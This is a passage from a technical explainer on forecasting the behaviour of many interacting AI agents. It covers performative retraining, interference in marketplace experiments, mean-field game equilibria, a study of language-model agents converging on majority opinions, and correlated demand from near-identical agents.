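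Farina and Perdomo get around the problem by letting the operator choose at random among several models. An algorithm's *regret* is how much worse its sequence of models did than the best single model in hindsight, and a *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero. They prove that if an operator runs any such algorithm and then picks randomly from the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however the population reacts. In the alternating example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch is enough to make the models approach ½. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) had also found that including data from earlier deployments made retraining converge for a broader class of problems, and faster in its tests.

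The result is of limited use as a forecast because it concerns the average over a whole run and doesn't predict which mixture will emerge or what the next version of the model will do. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and others that finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1. They also note that in some constructed cases the stable solution has the highest possible loss, so stability doesn't guarantee good performance.

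According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the constant that determines whether retraining converges also determines whether an operator can attach valid uncertainty ranges to the predictions afterwards.

### Measuring the reaction in deployment

The response function has been known so far, but in practice agent 1's operator has to estimate it. The most direct experiment is to switch a policy on and off over time, which online platforms call a switchback test. Agent 1 could bid 0.444 in some blocks of rounds and 0.5 in others, in random order, and its operator could compare agent 2's average bids under each. Agent 2's average bid would fall from 0.222 to 0.207, a reaction of −0.27 per unit increase in agent 1's bid.

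That is a small change to detect. If agent 2's average bid varies between blocks for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.05, agent 1's operator needs about 200 blocks of each kind to reduce the standard error to a third of the effect. A bigger switch would need fewer blocks but do more harm if it turned out badly. The blocks also have to be long enough for agent 2 to respond, or the operator may wrongly conclude that a fixed background is good enough.

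An operator that sees only prices can instead estimate its price impact, which is how much the price moves for each unit it adds to its own bid. The impact would be exactly 1 against a frozen rival, but it is 0.75 near the stable point because agent 2 withdraws 0.25 for each unit that agent 1 adds. The operator can therefore infer the reaction from the price alone. It should randomise its bids here too, because otherwise it will tend to bid high in busy hours, when the price would have risen anyway, and mistake the effect of extra demand for its own impact. Traders must also estimate how long the impact lasts, which differed between the two simulated markets of Balch and colleagues.

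Even a rough estimate of agent 2's reaction helps. Suppose the operator measures agent 2's bid and the slope of −0.25 at the stable point, and assumes a straight line. The best bid under that assumption is 0.64, which actually earns 0.96. This achieves about two thirds of the possible gain over 0.89, although the operator could not have learned from the straight-line estimate that agent 2 drops out at 1.

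### Why an ordinary A/B test gives the wrong answer

In an A/B test, a company applies a change to a random half of its users or products and compares the halves. This works only if treating one unit doesn't affect the others' outcomes. Statisticians call such effects *interference*, and they nearly always occur between units that share a resource.

The 100 agents from the end of the previous section each bid 0.01 and earn 0.0100. Suppose they all use bidding software from one company, which tests a 10% higher bid on 50 of them. The price rises from 1 to 1.05, the treated agents earn 0.00995 and the untreated ones 0.00905, so the test shows a 10% improvement. If the company then gives the new version to everyone, earnings fall by 10%, as before. The treated agents earned more than the comparison group only by taking capacity from it.

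*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias on Airbnb, the accommodation marketplace. The researchers used search histories to group listings that guests tend to view together. In a quarter of the groups, they assigned each listing separately to treatment or control, as in an ordinary A/B test. In the rest, they assigned whole groups. The treatment raised the fee that guests paid to book with long-standing hosts, while the control lowered it. Guests put off by a higher price could book a cheaper listing nearby, which inflated bookings for the control listings.

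The listing-by-listing test showed a loss of 0.207 bookings per listing, in units that the researchers rescaled to keep the company's figures private. In this preprint they estimate that 32.60% of that effect was interference bias, and they treat this as a lower bound. A second experiment, on the prices that Airbnb suggests to hosts, gave a larger point estimate of the bias, 54.16%, but it wasn't statistically significant, partly because only some hosts follow the suggestions.

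Randomising whole groups, markets or regions reduces the bias because most of the competition then happens between units with the same treatment, but it also leaves far fewer independent units to compare. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) found in simulations that grouping cut the bias significantly but made the estimates much noisier. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) gives this as one reason companies often use the simpler designs despite the bias.

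The results of a well-designed trial may still not hold for people outside it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that affect both an app's existing users and its potential ones. In its worst case, existing users behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the trial looks like a success even though the model will fail in the wider population.

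### Several learners at once

A response function treats the others as a population that reacts but doesn't learn, but often several companies retrain their models on data from the same customers. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes banks that compete for one pool of borrowers from banks with their own borrowers, who also look at what other banks offer. In both cases, each bank's data depend on every bank's model.

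*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends both solution concepts to this setting. At a stable equilibrium, no learner gains by retraining on the data it currently sees. At a Nash equilibrium, each learner also takes into account how its own model changes the data, with the other learners' models held fixed. The two equilibria differ here because the data come from customers who react to every learner, including the one being retrained. They coincided in the bidding game because agent 1's data consisted entirely of its competitor's bid.

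With the constants defined as before for each learner $i$, repeated retraining converges if

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i\beta_i}{\gamma_i}\right)^2}<1 .$$

If each learner's ratio is 0.25, which is well within the limit for a single learner, the theorem guarantees that retraining will settle with up to 15 learners. Retraining may still settle with more, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

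To reach the Nash equilibrium instead, the learners need an estimate of their own effect on the data. Narang and colleagues have them compute it during training with what is essentially a continuous version of the on/off experiment. Each learner adds random noise to its decision, compares the resulting data with data collected without the noise, and updates a linear estimate of the effect.

They tried both approaches in a simulation of two ride-hailing platforms, based on Uber and Lyft data from Boston. On their measure of joint performance, the platforms achieved 83% of the best possible result at the stable equilibrium and 90% at the Nash equilibrium. The researchers assumed, as a rule of thumb, that a 50% price increase cuts demand by 75%, so the simulation illustrates the method but doesn't show what either company would gain.

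Adding learners can also stop the system from settling at all. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, model several learners who forecast the same outcome, and whose forecasts push it in the opposite direction. They have in mind hedge funds whose trades move the prices they are trying to predict. Each learner has an influence, comparable to a fund's capital, and $L$ is the sum of these influences. In their simulated example all learners start from the same model, with a weight $p$ on one of two features, and update it by

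$$p_{t+1}=\frac{p_t}{p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{\alpha(p_t-0.7)}},\qquad \alpha=20\,\eta\,(1+L),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The stable point is 0.7 whatever the values of $\eta$ and $L$, and in this model it is optimal too. Close to it, each update multiplies the error by $1-0.21\alpha$, so errors shrink only if $\alpha$ is below about 9.5. With $\eta=0.05$ and learners of influence 1, eight learners can settle and nine cannot.

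At $L=14$ and the same learning rate, Piliouras and Yu's simulation is chaotic. They prove that for any fixed learning rate, a large enough total influence leads to chaos, meaning that many starting points have paths that repeatedly come close together and separate again. Lowering the learning rate restores convergence for a given $L$, but adding enough learners can undo this. An analyst who calculated only the stable point would predict 0.7 in every case and would be badly wrong in the chaotic ones.

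Farina and Perdomo's result also covers any number of learners, however influential, provided that each uses a no-regret algorithm. This doesn't conflict with Piliouras and Yu's result, because Piliouras and Yu's learners keep a fixed learning rate, while the gradient methods that Farina and Perdomo analyse take smaller and smaller steps, and the guarantee for those methods again concerns only the average over the run.

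### When the response function itself changes

The analysis by Perdomo and colleagues depends on an explicit assumption that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. This is a reasonable approximation for a large population of borrowers over a few months. It is much less reasonable for a handful of AI systems whose operators can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. Farina and Perdomo allow the response to depend on the whole history of deployed models, but they prove only that the sequence of models performs well in hindsight, which doesn't help an operator predict the next response.

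Suppose agent 1 has moved to the optimal bid of 1, and agent 2's operator then finds a more valuable use for the computing power, so that agent 2 also values a unit at 2. The old response function, which was accurate before this change, predicts a reply of zero to a bid of 1, but agent 2's best reply is now 0.414. Agent 1 therefore earns 0.41 instead of 1.00. It would have earned 0.50 by staying at 0.444.

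Agent 2's operator may also start to anticipate agent 1. If it measures how agent 1 used to reply to its bids and optimises against that response, it will commit to a bid of 0.125. If agent 1 is committed to 1 at the same time, agent 1 earns 0.78 and agent 2 loses 0.01. Both operators' forecasts are wrong because each assumed the other agent would react. In a related result from Narang and colleagues' ride-hailing simulation, a platform that modelled the reactions to prices earned more against a competitor that ignored them than against one that also modelled them.

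Repeating the on/off experiment would reveal such changes, but agent 2's operator can influence its result. If agent 2 keeps bidding 0.222 whenever agent 1 tries a bid of 1, agent 2 loses 0.04 in each of those rounds. If this persuades agent 1's operator that high bids don't drive agent 2 out, and agent 1 goes back to bidding 0.444, agent 2 earns 0.11 in every round after that.

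## Mean-field models of a large population

Agent 2 could gain by misleading agent 1's operator only because agent 2's bid made up a large part of the price. In a market with thousands of bidders, one bid hardly moves the price, so no bidder has a reason to bid just to influence the others. An analyst also couldn't measure how each agent reacts to every other agent, since 1,000 agents form nearly half a million pairs. A mean-field model replaces the individual agents with a *mean field*, the distribution of states or actions across the population. Each agent responds only to that distribution, which the agents produce together.

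### From the crowd to a policy and back

Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, set out the standard version for a population that has settled down. The model takes four steps.

1. Start with a population distribution $\mu$, where $\mu(s)$ is the share of agents in state $s$.
2. Take one representative agent and hold $\mu$ fixed. The agent's rewards and its chances of moving between states may depend on $\mu$, so a policy $\pi$ earns
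$$J(\pi;\mu)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t,\mu)\right],\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,\mu).$$
Find the policy that earns the most, which is the best response $BR(\mu)$.
3. Suppose that everyone adopts $\pi$. The population then settles into a distribution $M(\pi)$ that reproduces itself from one step to the next:
$$\mu(s')=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,\mu).$$
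4. Look for a pair that agrees in both directions, $\pi^*\in BR(\mu^*)$ and $\mu^*=M(\pi^*)$. This pair is a *mean-field equilibrium*.

In one of Magnino and colleagues' test problems, an epidemic, people choose how much to socialise on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, a healthy person's chance of infection is 0.5 times that choice times the share of people infected, and an infected person recovers with probability 0.1. In the long run, 80% of the population is infected if all healthy people choose 1, and 20% if they all choose 0.25. The map $M$ from policies to populations gives these percentages.

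The reward for socialising is up to 1 per step, and the penalty for being infected is 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, healthy people want to socialise fully when fewer than about 11% of the population is infected and to stay at home when more are. As long as the disease is present, the equilibrium therefore has about 11% infected and healthy people socialising at an average level of 0.22, which is just enough to keep the infected share constant.

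In a mean-field model, the representative agent takes the population's behaviour as given, as in a fixed-background model. But that behaviour must match what would result if every agent used the representative agent's policy.

The 100 agents that each bid 0.01 in the shared-capacity game show what this changes. The mean field here is the distribution of bids, and an agent needs to know only its total, the price $X$. An agent that takes $X$ as given earns

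$$u=V\frac{x}{X}-x=x\left(\frac{V}{X}-1\right).$$

At the logged price of 1, every 0.01 added to a bid buys capacity worth 0.02, so each of the 100 agents would gain by raising its bid. This holds until the price reaches $V=2$. Above 2, each agent does best by bidding nothing. The mean-field price is therefore 2, with an average bid of 0.02. Each agent pays 0.02 for capacity worth 0.02, so its net gain is zero.

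The mean-field model correctly predicts that the profit that each operator forecast from the log will disappear. It needs no record of past reactions, but it needs the agents' objectives as an input and assumes that the agents pursue them well.

### Calculating the equilibrium

The obvious method, alternating between the two maps, fails immediately in the bidding game. It finds the best response to the current crowd, works out the crowd that this response produces, and repeats. Suppose each agent can spend at most 0.04. At a price of 1, everyone bids 0.04 and the price becomes 4. Everyone then bids nothing, which makes capacity almost free, so everyone bids 0.04 again. The calculated price keeps alternating between 0 and 4 and never comes near 2.

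*Fictitious play* fixes this by having agents respond to the average of all the crowds so far. In the first four rounds, starting from the logged price, it gives:

| Round | Average price so far | Best bid | Price if everyone bids this | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 4 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.04 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |

After $k$ rounds the average is off by $1/(k+1)$, so after 99 rounds it is 2.01. The best bid never converges, but the policy that averages the rounds converges to bidding 0.04 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 0.02.

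Plain iteration and fictitious play are both cases of one update,

$$\mu_k=(1-\lambda_k)\,\mu_{k-1}+\lambda_k\,M(\pi_k),\qquad \pi_k\in BR(\mu_{k-1}).$$

Plain iteration sets $\lambda_k=1$, and fictitious play sets $\lambda_k=1/(k+1)$. A *damped* iteration keeps $\lambda_k$ constant at a value below 1. With $\lambda_k=0.1$, the price in this game ends up alternating between 1.89 and 2.11, which may be close enough. These rounds are steps in a calculation and don't describe what the agents would do on successive days. Real agents that all replied to yesterday's price might well keep jumping.

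Plain iteration always works if the combined map from $\mu$ to $M(BR(\mu))$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two crowds closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Magnino and colleagues prove that this condition is almost useless when states and actions are finite. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies, and a unique best response must be one of them. As the crowd changes gradually, the best response either stays the same or jumps to another policy. If it never jumps, every crowd has the same best response, so the others' behaviour never affects what an agent should do.

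Analysts can remove the jumps by assuming that agents choose better actions more often, rather than always choosing the best one. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) point out in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that this smoothing introduces a lasting error into the equilibrium.

A more useful condition, which Lasry and Lions introduced, is that agents dislike crowds. If $g(s,\mu)$ is the part of the reward that depends on the population, it requires

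$$\sum_s\big(g(s,\mu)-g(s,\nu)\big)\big(\mu(s)-\nu(s)\big)\le 0$$

for any two populations $\mu$ and $\nu$. In words, the states that gain members must, on balance, become less attractive. When the inequality is strict and the crowd affects only rewards, there is one equilibrium, and researchers have proved that fictitious play converges to it, at least in a continuous-time version.

The condition fails when agents prefer to be where others are. In another of Magnino and colleagues' test problems, people choose between two beach bars and prefer the busier one. Everyone could end up at either bar, so there are two equilibria. Two algorithms found different equilibria. An analyst who ran only one of them would have confidently forecast one bar, with an even chance of being wrong.

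Magnino and colleagues compared eight algorithms on such problems and on randomly generated games. They measured *exploitability*, the most one agent could gain by abandoning the policy everyone else uses. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium. The table gives averages over ten random games of each size. Mirror descent adjusts a policy gradually using accumulated estimates of each action's value. Particle swarm searches among many candidate policies for the least exploitable one.

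| Algorithm | 5 states, 5 actions | 25 states, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 1.65 | 0.0010 |
| Damped iteration | 1.45 | 0.0009 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.0026 |
| Mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.44 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 | 3.86 |

Plain iteration almost solved the larger games, although no contraction theorem covers them. On the small games its average was 1.65 with a standard deviation of 3.30, so a few bad failures probably account for most of that average. The two groups also differ in how rewards depend on the crowd, so size may not fully explain the difference in results.

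Fictitious play often converged even where no theorem guarantees it. Mirror descent did well on many of the hand-built problems but needed careful tuning. Magnino and colleagues advise researchers to try plain iteration before more elaborate methods. In their main tests, every algorithm had the exact rules of the game, which an operator in a real market wouldn't have.

### How large the population has to be

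In the shared-capacity game with $V=2$ and $N$ agents, the Nash price is $2(N-1)/N$. It is below 2 because each agent lowers its bid a little, knowing that its own bid raises the price. The mean-field model leaves out this effect.

| Agents | Nash price | Mean-field price | Nash payoff per agent | Mean-field payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.0002 | 0 |

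The price forecast is useless for two agents, about 11% too high for ten and 1% too high for a hundred. The payoff forecast is zero in every row, so it always misses each agent's entire profit. The absolute error becomes tiny as the population grows, since 100 agents together earn only 0.02. A cloud provider with 100 customers could use the mean-field model to forecast the price, but a customer deciding whether bidding is worth its fixed costs would need a more exact model.

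Randomness in the agents' bids adds another error. If each of 100 agents independently bids 0.04 or nothing with equal probability, the price averages 2 but has a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the 0.02 error from ignoring each agent's own influence. This random error also shrinks more slowly as the population grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $1/N$. If every agent bids 0.02, the random error disappears, so its size depends on how individual agents bid, even when the average bid is the same.

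In a game with many steps, an early random error can grow. Yardim and colleagues proved how fast. They had all $N$ agents use the mean-field policy for $H$ steps and bounded its exploitability in the finite game. If a difference between two population distributions can grow by at most a factor $L$ per step, the bound is of order

$$\frac{H^2\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1})}{\sqrt N}.$$

For $L=1$ this is $H^3/\sqrt N$, so doubling the horizon requires 64 times as many agents to keep the same guarantee. For $L=2$ and a long horizon, each additional step requires about four times as many agents.

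Yardim and colleagues constructed a game to show that this growth can really occur and isn't just a weakness of the proof. Each agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability, and small imbalances between the sides reinforce themselves. The mean-field model predicts an equal split at every even step. With $N$ agents, chance makes the split uneven by about $1/\sqrt N$, and the imbalance grows at least fivefold every two steps until everyone is on the same side. For 10,000 agents, the initial imbalance is about 1%, and this takes roughly six steps. With a million agents, it would take only about three steps more.

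In this game, each agent can gain a lot by deviating from the mean-field policy unless the number of agents $N$ is at least of order $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Ignoring the constant factor, that means about a thousand agents for 10 steps and a billion for 30.

They also studied populations that settle into a stationary distribution. If differences between distributions never grow, exploitability shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the bound. They found games without this property in which exploitability shrinks no faster than $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At that rate, with $\gamma = 0.9$, halving the exploitability takes about 96 times as many agents.

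These are worst cases, and the explosive growth doesn't occur if the crowd affects only rewards and not how agents move between states. An analyst can check for it by simulating a few hundred agents several times from slightly different starting points. If the runs diverge, the mean-field path isn't a safe long-range forecast, even for a very large population.

A mean-field model is also not always easier to solve than the original game. Yardim and colleagues proved that finding its equilibrium is, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with several players, a problem with no known fast general algorithm. In the stationary case, even working out where the population settles under one fixed policy can be that hard. The methods in the table above work because many games have additional structure.

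### When the agents aren't alike

The basic model assumes that all agents have the same goals and options, and that each responds to the same overall distribution. Analysts can relax each assumption, but they then need more data.

If there are several types of bidder, each type gets its own distribution and best response. Suppose that 50 of the 100 bidders value a full unit at 2 and the other 50 value it at 1, again with budgets of 0.04. A model with one type and the average value of 1.5 predicts a price of 1.5 and equal average shares. A model with two types predicts a price of 2, with the high-value bidders spending their entire budgets and the low-value bidders getting nothing.

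A single very large agent doesn't belong in a distribution, so the usual approach is to model it individually and treat the small agents as a population that responds to it. Suppose a large company values a full unit at 3 and enters a market in which many small agents have driven the price to 2. The small agents withdraw whenever the price would exceed 2, so the company can bid 2, take the whole capacity without raising the price, and earn 1.00. If it instead assumed that the small agents' total bid would stay at 2, it would bid 0.45 and expect to earn 0.10. The mean-field model of the small agents supplies their response function, which the company would otherwise have to measure.

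Agents may also respond mainly to their neighbours, such as others using the same data centre. The model then needs a local distribution in place of the population distribution $\mu$. If group $j$ has distribution $\mu_j$ and is connected to group $i$ with strength $w_{ij}$, an agent in group $i$ responds to $\sum_j w_{ij}\mu_j$. For very large networks, mathematicians replace the table of strengths with a continuous function called a graphon. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns populations that share a goal, cites a graphon version for cooperating agents and a separate approach for large teams that compete. To use any of these, an analyst needs to know who is connected to whom, and in a market of competing companies that information is often private.

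### Shared shocks

In a large population, independent accidents average out, but a shock that affects every member at once, such as a power cut or a sudden rise in demand, does not. Researchers call this *common noise*.

Suppose that in each hour a full unit is worth either 1 or 3 to every bidder, with equal probability, and that all bidders know which before they bid. The mean-field price is then 1 or 3, so a forecast of 2 matches the average price but is wrong every hour, however large the population is.

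The equilibrium therefore has to describe a price or distribution for every possible sequence of shocks. In the model that *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026) uses, shocks are the only source of uncertainty about the population, so the current distribution, the current shock and everyone's policy together determine the next distribution. An analyst can draw many random sequences of shocks, calculate the population's path for each, and report the range of results.

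Common noise also means that an agent can no longer work out in advance what the population will be doing at each step. It has to observe the population, so its policy becomes $\pi(a\mid s,\mu)$. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, adapted fictitious play to calculate such policies, then trained imitators on the behaviour of a population in equilibrium. In three simulated environments, imitators that ignored the population failed to reproduce the equilibrium.

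Their theorems treat one imitator joining the original population separately from a whole population of imitators. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $\delta$ the largest average difference at any step between the imitator's action probabilities and the original's, and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward per step. A single imitator among the originals receives a total reward within $H^2\delta r_{\max}$ of theirs. With $H=20$, $\delta=0.001$ and $r_{\max}=1$, the two totals differ by at most 0.4, out of a maximum of 20.

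If everyone is an imitator, small errors change the crowd, which changes what the imitators do next. The bound on exploitability then contains the factor $(1+L_P+L_E)^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $L_P$ measures how strongly the crowd affects movement between states, and $L_E$ measures how strongly it affects the policy. If $L_P+L_E=1$, this factor alone exceeds a million after 20 steps, which makes the bound too large to give a useful guarantee.

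Training the imitators to match the population's overall distribution of states and actions, instead of individual choices, gives a bound that grows much more slowly with the horizon. An AI company that copies successful bidding behaviour from logs could therefore see its first copy perform as expected, yet be unable to reliably predict a market in which every bidder uses such a copy.

Lambrecht and Laurière wrote in June 2026 that nobody had yet learned mean-field models with common noise from data. Further work has followed, including *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise* in October 2026.

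### When the model itself is wrong

An operator usually estimates the transition probabilities $P$ from data or a simulator, and may get them wrong. In a large population these errors can reinforce each other, because every agent reacts to a population whose actual distribution differs from the one the model predicted. *Robust* mean-field games replace the single $P$ with a set of plausible ones, and each agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set.

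In *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider a version in which agents no longer know how the population will evolve, so their policies may depend on its current distribution, as with common noise. The researchers prove that an equilibrium with continuous policies is approximately a Nash equilibrium in a sufficiently large finite population.

*Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026) uses a different definition, in which policies depend only on an agent's own state. It adds the worst-case probabilities $p^*$ to the equilibrium, so that the policy is best against $p^*$, $p^*$ is worst for the policy, and together they reproduce the population. It then gives an example in which this equilibrium is a bad approximation for every $N$, because one agent can always gain at least a fixed amount by deviating. The worst case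 for one agent can include bad luck for all the others that pushes the whole population away from $\mu^*$, and adding agents doesn't average this away.

Wang recovers an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ under additional assumptions that rule such cases out. He also proves that a damped iteration converges if the population forgets its starting point quickly and reacts weakly enough to changes in the crowd. In his simulations, agents moved around a ring towards a rewarded location and lost reward where it was crowded. The robust policy lost much less than the ordinary one when the probabilities were wrong.

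A robust equilibrium is more useful for choosing a cautious policy than for predicting what will happen. Its payoff is what the agent would earn in the worst case, which is too low for a central estimate. Also, in both papers, how states change is uncertain but the agents' goals are known. With AI systems from many companies, an operator seems at least as likely to be wrong about the other systems' goals as about how states change.

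### A mean field measured from language models

A mean-field model does not need to specify individuals' goals if someone measures how they respond to the population as a whole. The measured rule replaces the best response, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) simulated groups of agents using ten language models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent in a group of $N$ held one of two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z", and the groups started evenly divided. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree.

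Let $m$ be the lead of one opinion as a share of the group, so that a split of 30 to 20 gives $m=0.2$. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing the leading opinion closely followed

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(\beta m)\big),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$, which they call the *majority force*, measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

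The group's behaviour follows from this curve. Count the leading opinion as +1 and the other as −1. An agent that updates then chooses, on average,

$$(+1)\,P(m)+(-1)\,\big(1-P(m)\big)=2P(m)-1=\tanh(\beta m).$$

If this is larger than $m$, the lead tends to grow, and if it is smaller, the lead tends to shrink. It stops changing when

$$m=\tanh(\beta m).$$

An even split, $m=0$, always solves the equation. For small leads $\tanh(\beta m)$ is close to $\beta m$, so a small lead grows only if $\beta$ is above 1. In a group split 60 to 40, an agent with $\beta=0.8$ joins the majority with probability 58%, so the majority shrinks. With $\beta=1.5$ the probability is 65%, and the majority grows. It levels off at $m\approx0.86$, or about 93% of the group, since $\tanh(1.5\times0.86)\approx0.86$. By symmetry the other opinion could win by the same amount, so the model predicts the size of the majority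 but not which opinion it will hold.

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which the atoms tend to align with each other below a critical temperature.

Full agreement needs a stronger force. Even when everyone agrees, an agent that updates dissents with probability $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, so a group of $N$ agents keeps producing dissenters unless $\beta$ is above roughly $\tfrac12\ln N$, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that level, complete agreement happens only by rare coincidence, and the expected wait for it grows exponentially with group size.

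In 20 simulations with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached full agreement, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest group that could agree in a reasonable time at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's force was still well above the level required for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The timing evidence for the largest groups is limited to three runs of GPT-4 Turbo at 500 agents and one at 1,000.

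For most models $\beta$ fell as the group grew. A mean-field model normally becomes more accurate in larger populations, but here its main parameter also changes with size, which makes forecasting harder. Llama 3 70B, for example, had a $\beta$ of about 1.7 at its limit of 30 agents. Using that value for 500 agents would predict a large stable majority, which might not exist if $\beta$ has dropped below 1 at that size. An analyst has to measure $\beta$ at the population size being forecast, or at least at several sizes to see the trend.

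The rule also depends on what the agents are choosing between. With options called "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the curve no longer had the tanh shape, even after the researchers randomly swapped the names to cancel the preference. Rewording the prompt had little effect on the most capable models and somewhat more on the others. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the values of $\beta$ probably don't apply to current ones.

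*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports De Marzo's own caution that the study shows a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Neither option in the experiment was better than the other, and no agent gained or lost anything by its choice.

The prediction could reverse if the agents' choices affected their payoffs. Suppose 100 agents choose between two identical computing clusters, and each cluster divides its capacity equally among the agents that choose it. A mean-field equilibrium has 50 agents on each. If the agents instead followed the measured rule with $\beta=1.5$, about 93 would choose the same cluster, although any of them could get over ten times as much capacity by moving to the other. Finding out which forecast is closer would require repeating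 the experiment with agents competing for capacity.

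## When the other systems are near-copies of one another

Mean-field forecasts rely on individual differences averaging out. For example, the price that 100 randomly bidding agents produce has a standard deviation of 0.2 only if they choose independently. Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions may all bid high in the same hours without seeing one another's bids, whereas De Marzo's agents followed a majority they could see. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents' choices would raise the standard deviation of the price from 0.2 to 0.66.

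### Why more agents don't solve the problem

Suppose that each of $N$ agents requests one unit of a resource with probability $p$, and let $A$ be the total number of requests. One agent's choice has variance $p(1-p)$. If any two agents' choices have correlation $\rho$, their covariance is $\rho p(1-p)$. The variance of the total is the sum of the $N$ variances and the $N(N-1)$ covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, write it as

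$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

With $N=100$ and $p=0.5$, the standard deviation is 5 if choices are independent and 16.5 if $\rho=0.1$. To cover average demand plus two standard deviations, an operator needs 60 units of capacity in the first case and 83 in the second.

Dividing by $N$ shows what happens as the population grows:

$$\frac{\operatorname{sd}(A)}{N}=\sqrt{p(1-p)\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right]}.$$

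Adding agents shrinks only the last term. The $\rho$ before it stays the same, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents.

| Agents | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8% of the population | 21.8% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 15.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 15.8% |

At $\rho=0.1$, the total demand of even a million agents is as unpredictable, relative to their number, as that of ten independent agents. The correlation doesn't change the average demand, so a forecast that assumes independence is still correct about the average, but its range is much too narrow.

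The formula doesn't determine how often demand exceeds a given capacity, because groups with the same correlation can behave very differently. For example, one group of 100 agents might all make the same choice in 10% of rounds and choose independently in the rest. In another group, the agents always choose independently, but everyone's probability of requesting is either 34% or 66%, depending on the situation. Both groups have $p=0.5$ and $\rho=0.1$.

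| Capacity | Overload if independent | Overload if sometimes identical | Overload if probabilities shift together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.8% of rounds | 6.6% | 43% |
| 75 | almost never | 5% | 1% |

Language-model agents are probably better described by probabilities that shift from one situation to the next. Each copy samples its output separately, but copies that see the same situation have the same probabilities. An analyst with access to the model can run it many times on each of several past situations and record how often it requests the resource. If that frequency has mean $p$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across situations, the correlation between two copies' requests is $\rho=\sigma^2/[p(1-p)]$.

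Running the model on the current situation is even more useful, because the analyst then knows whether the probability is 34% or 66%, and the remaining standard deviation is only about 4.7. A cloud provider that knew its customers' models and prompts could therefore predict a population of near-copies quite accurately. But the customers' agents can't all use the same forecast. If they all see a forecast of spare capacity, they all request it and it runs out.

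### Three or four agents and a limited resource

Economists know this trap as the El Farol Bar problem, after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, people decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant unless it's crowded, knowing only its past attendance. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) explains that if everyone uses the same logic, either everyone goes or nobody does. In the economist Brian Arthur's original model, people used a variety of prediction rules, and attendance fluctuated widely but stayed near the level at which the bar becomes crowded.

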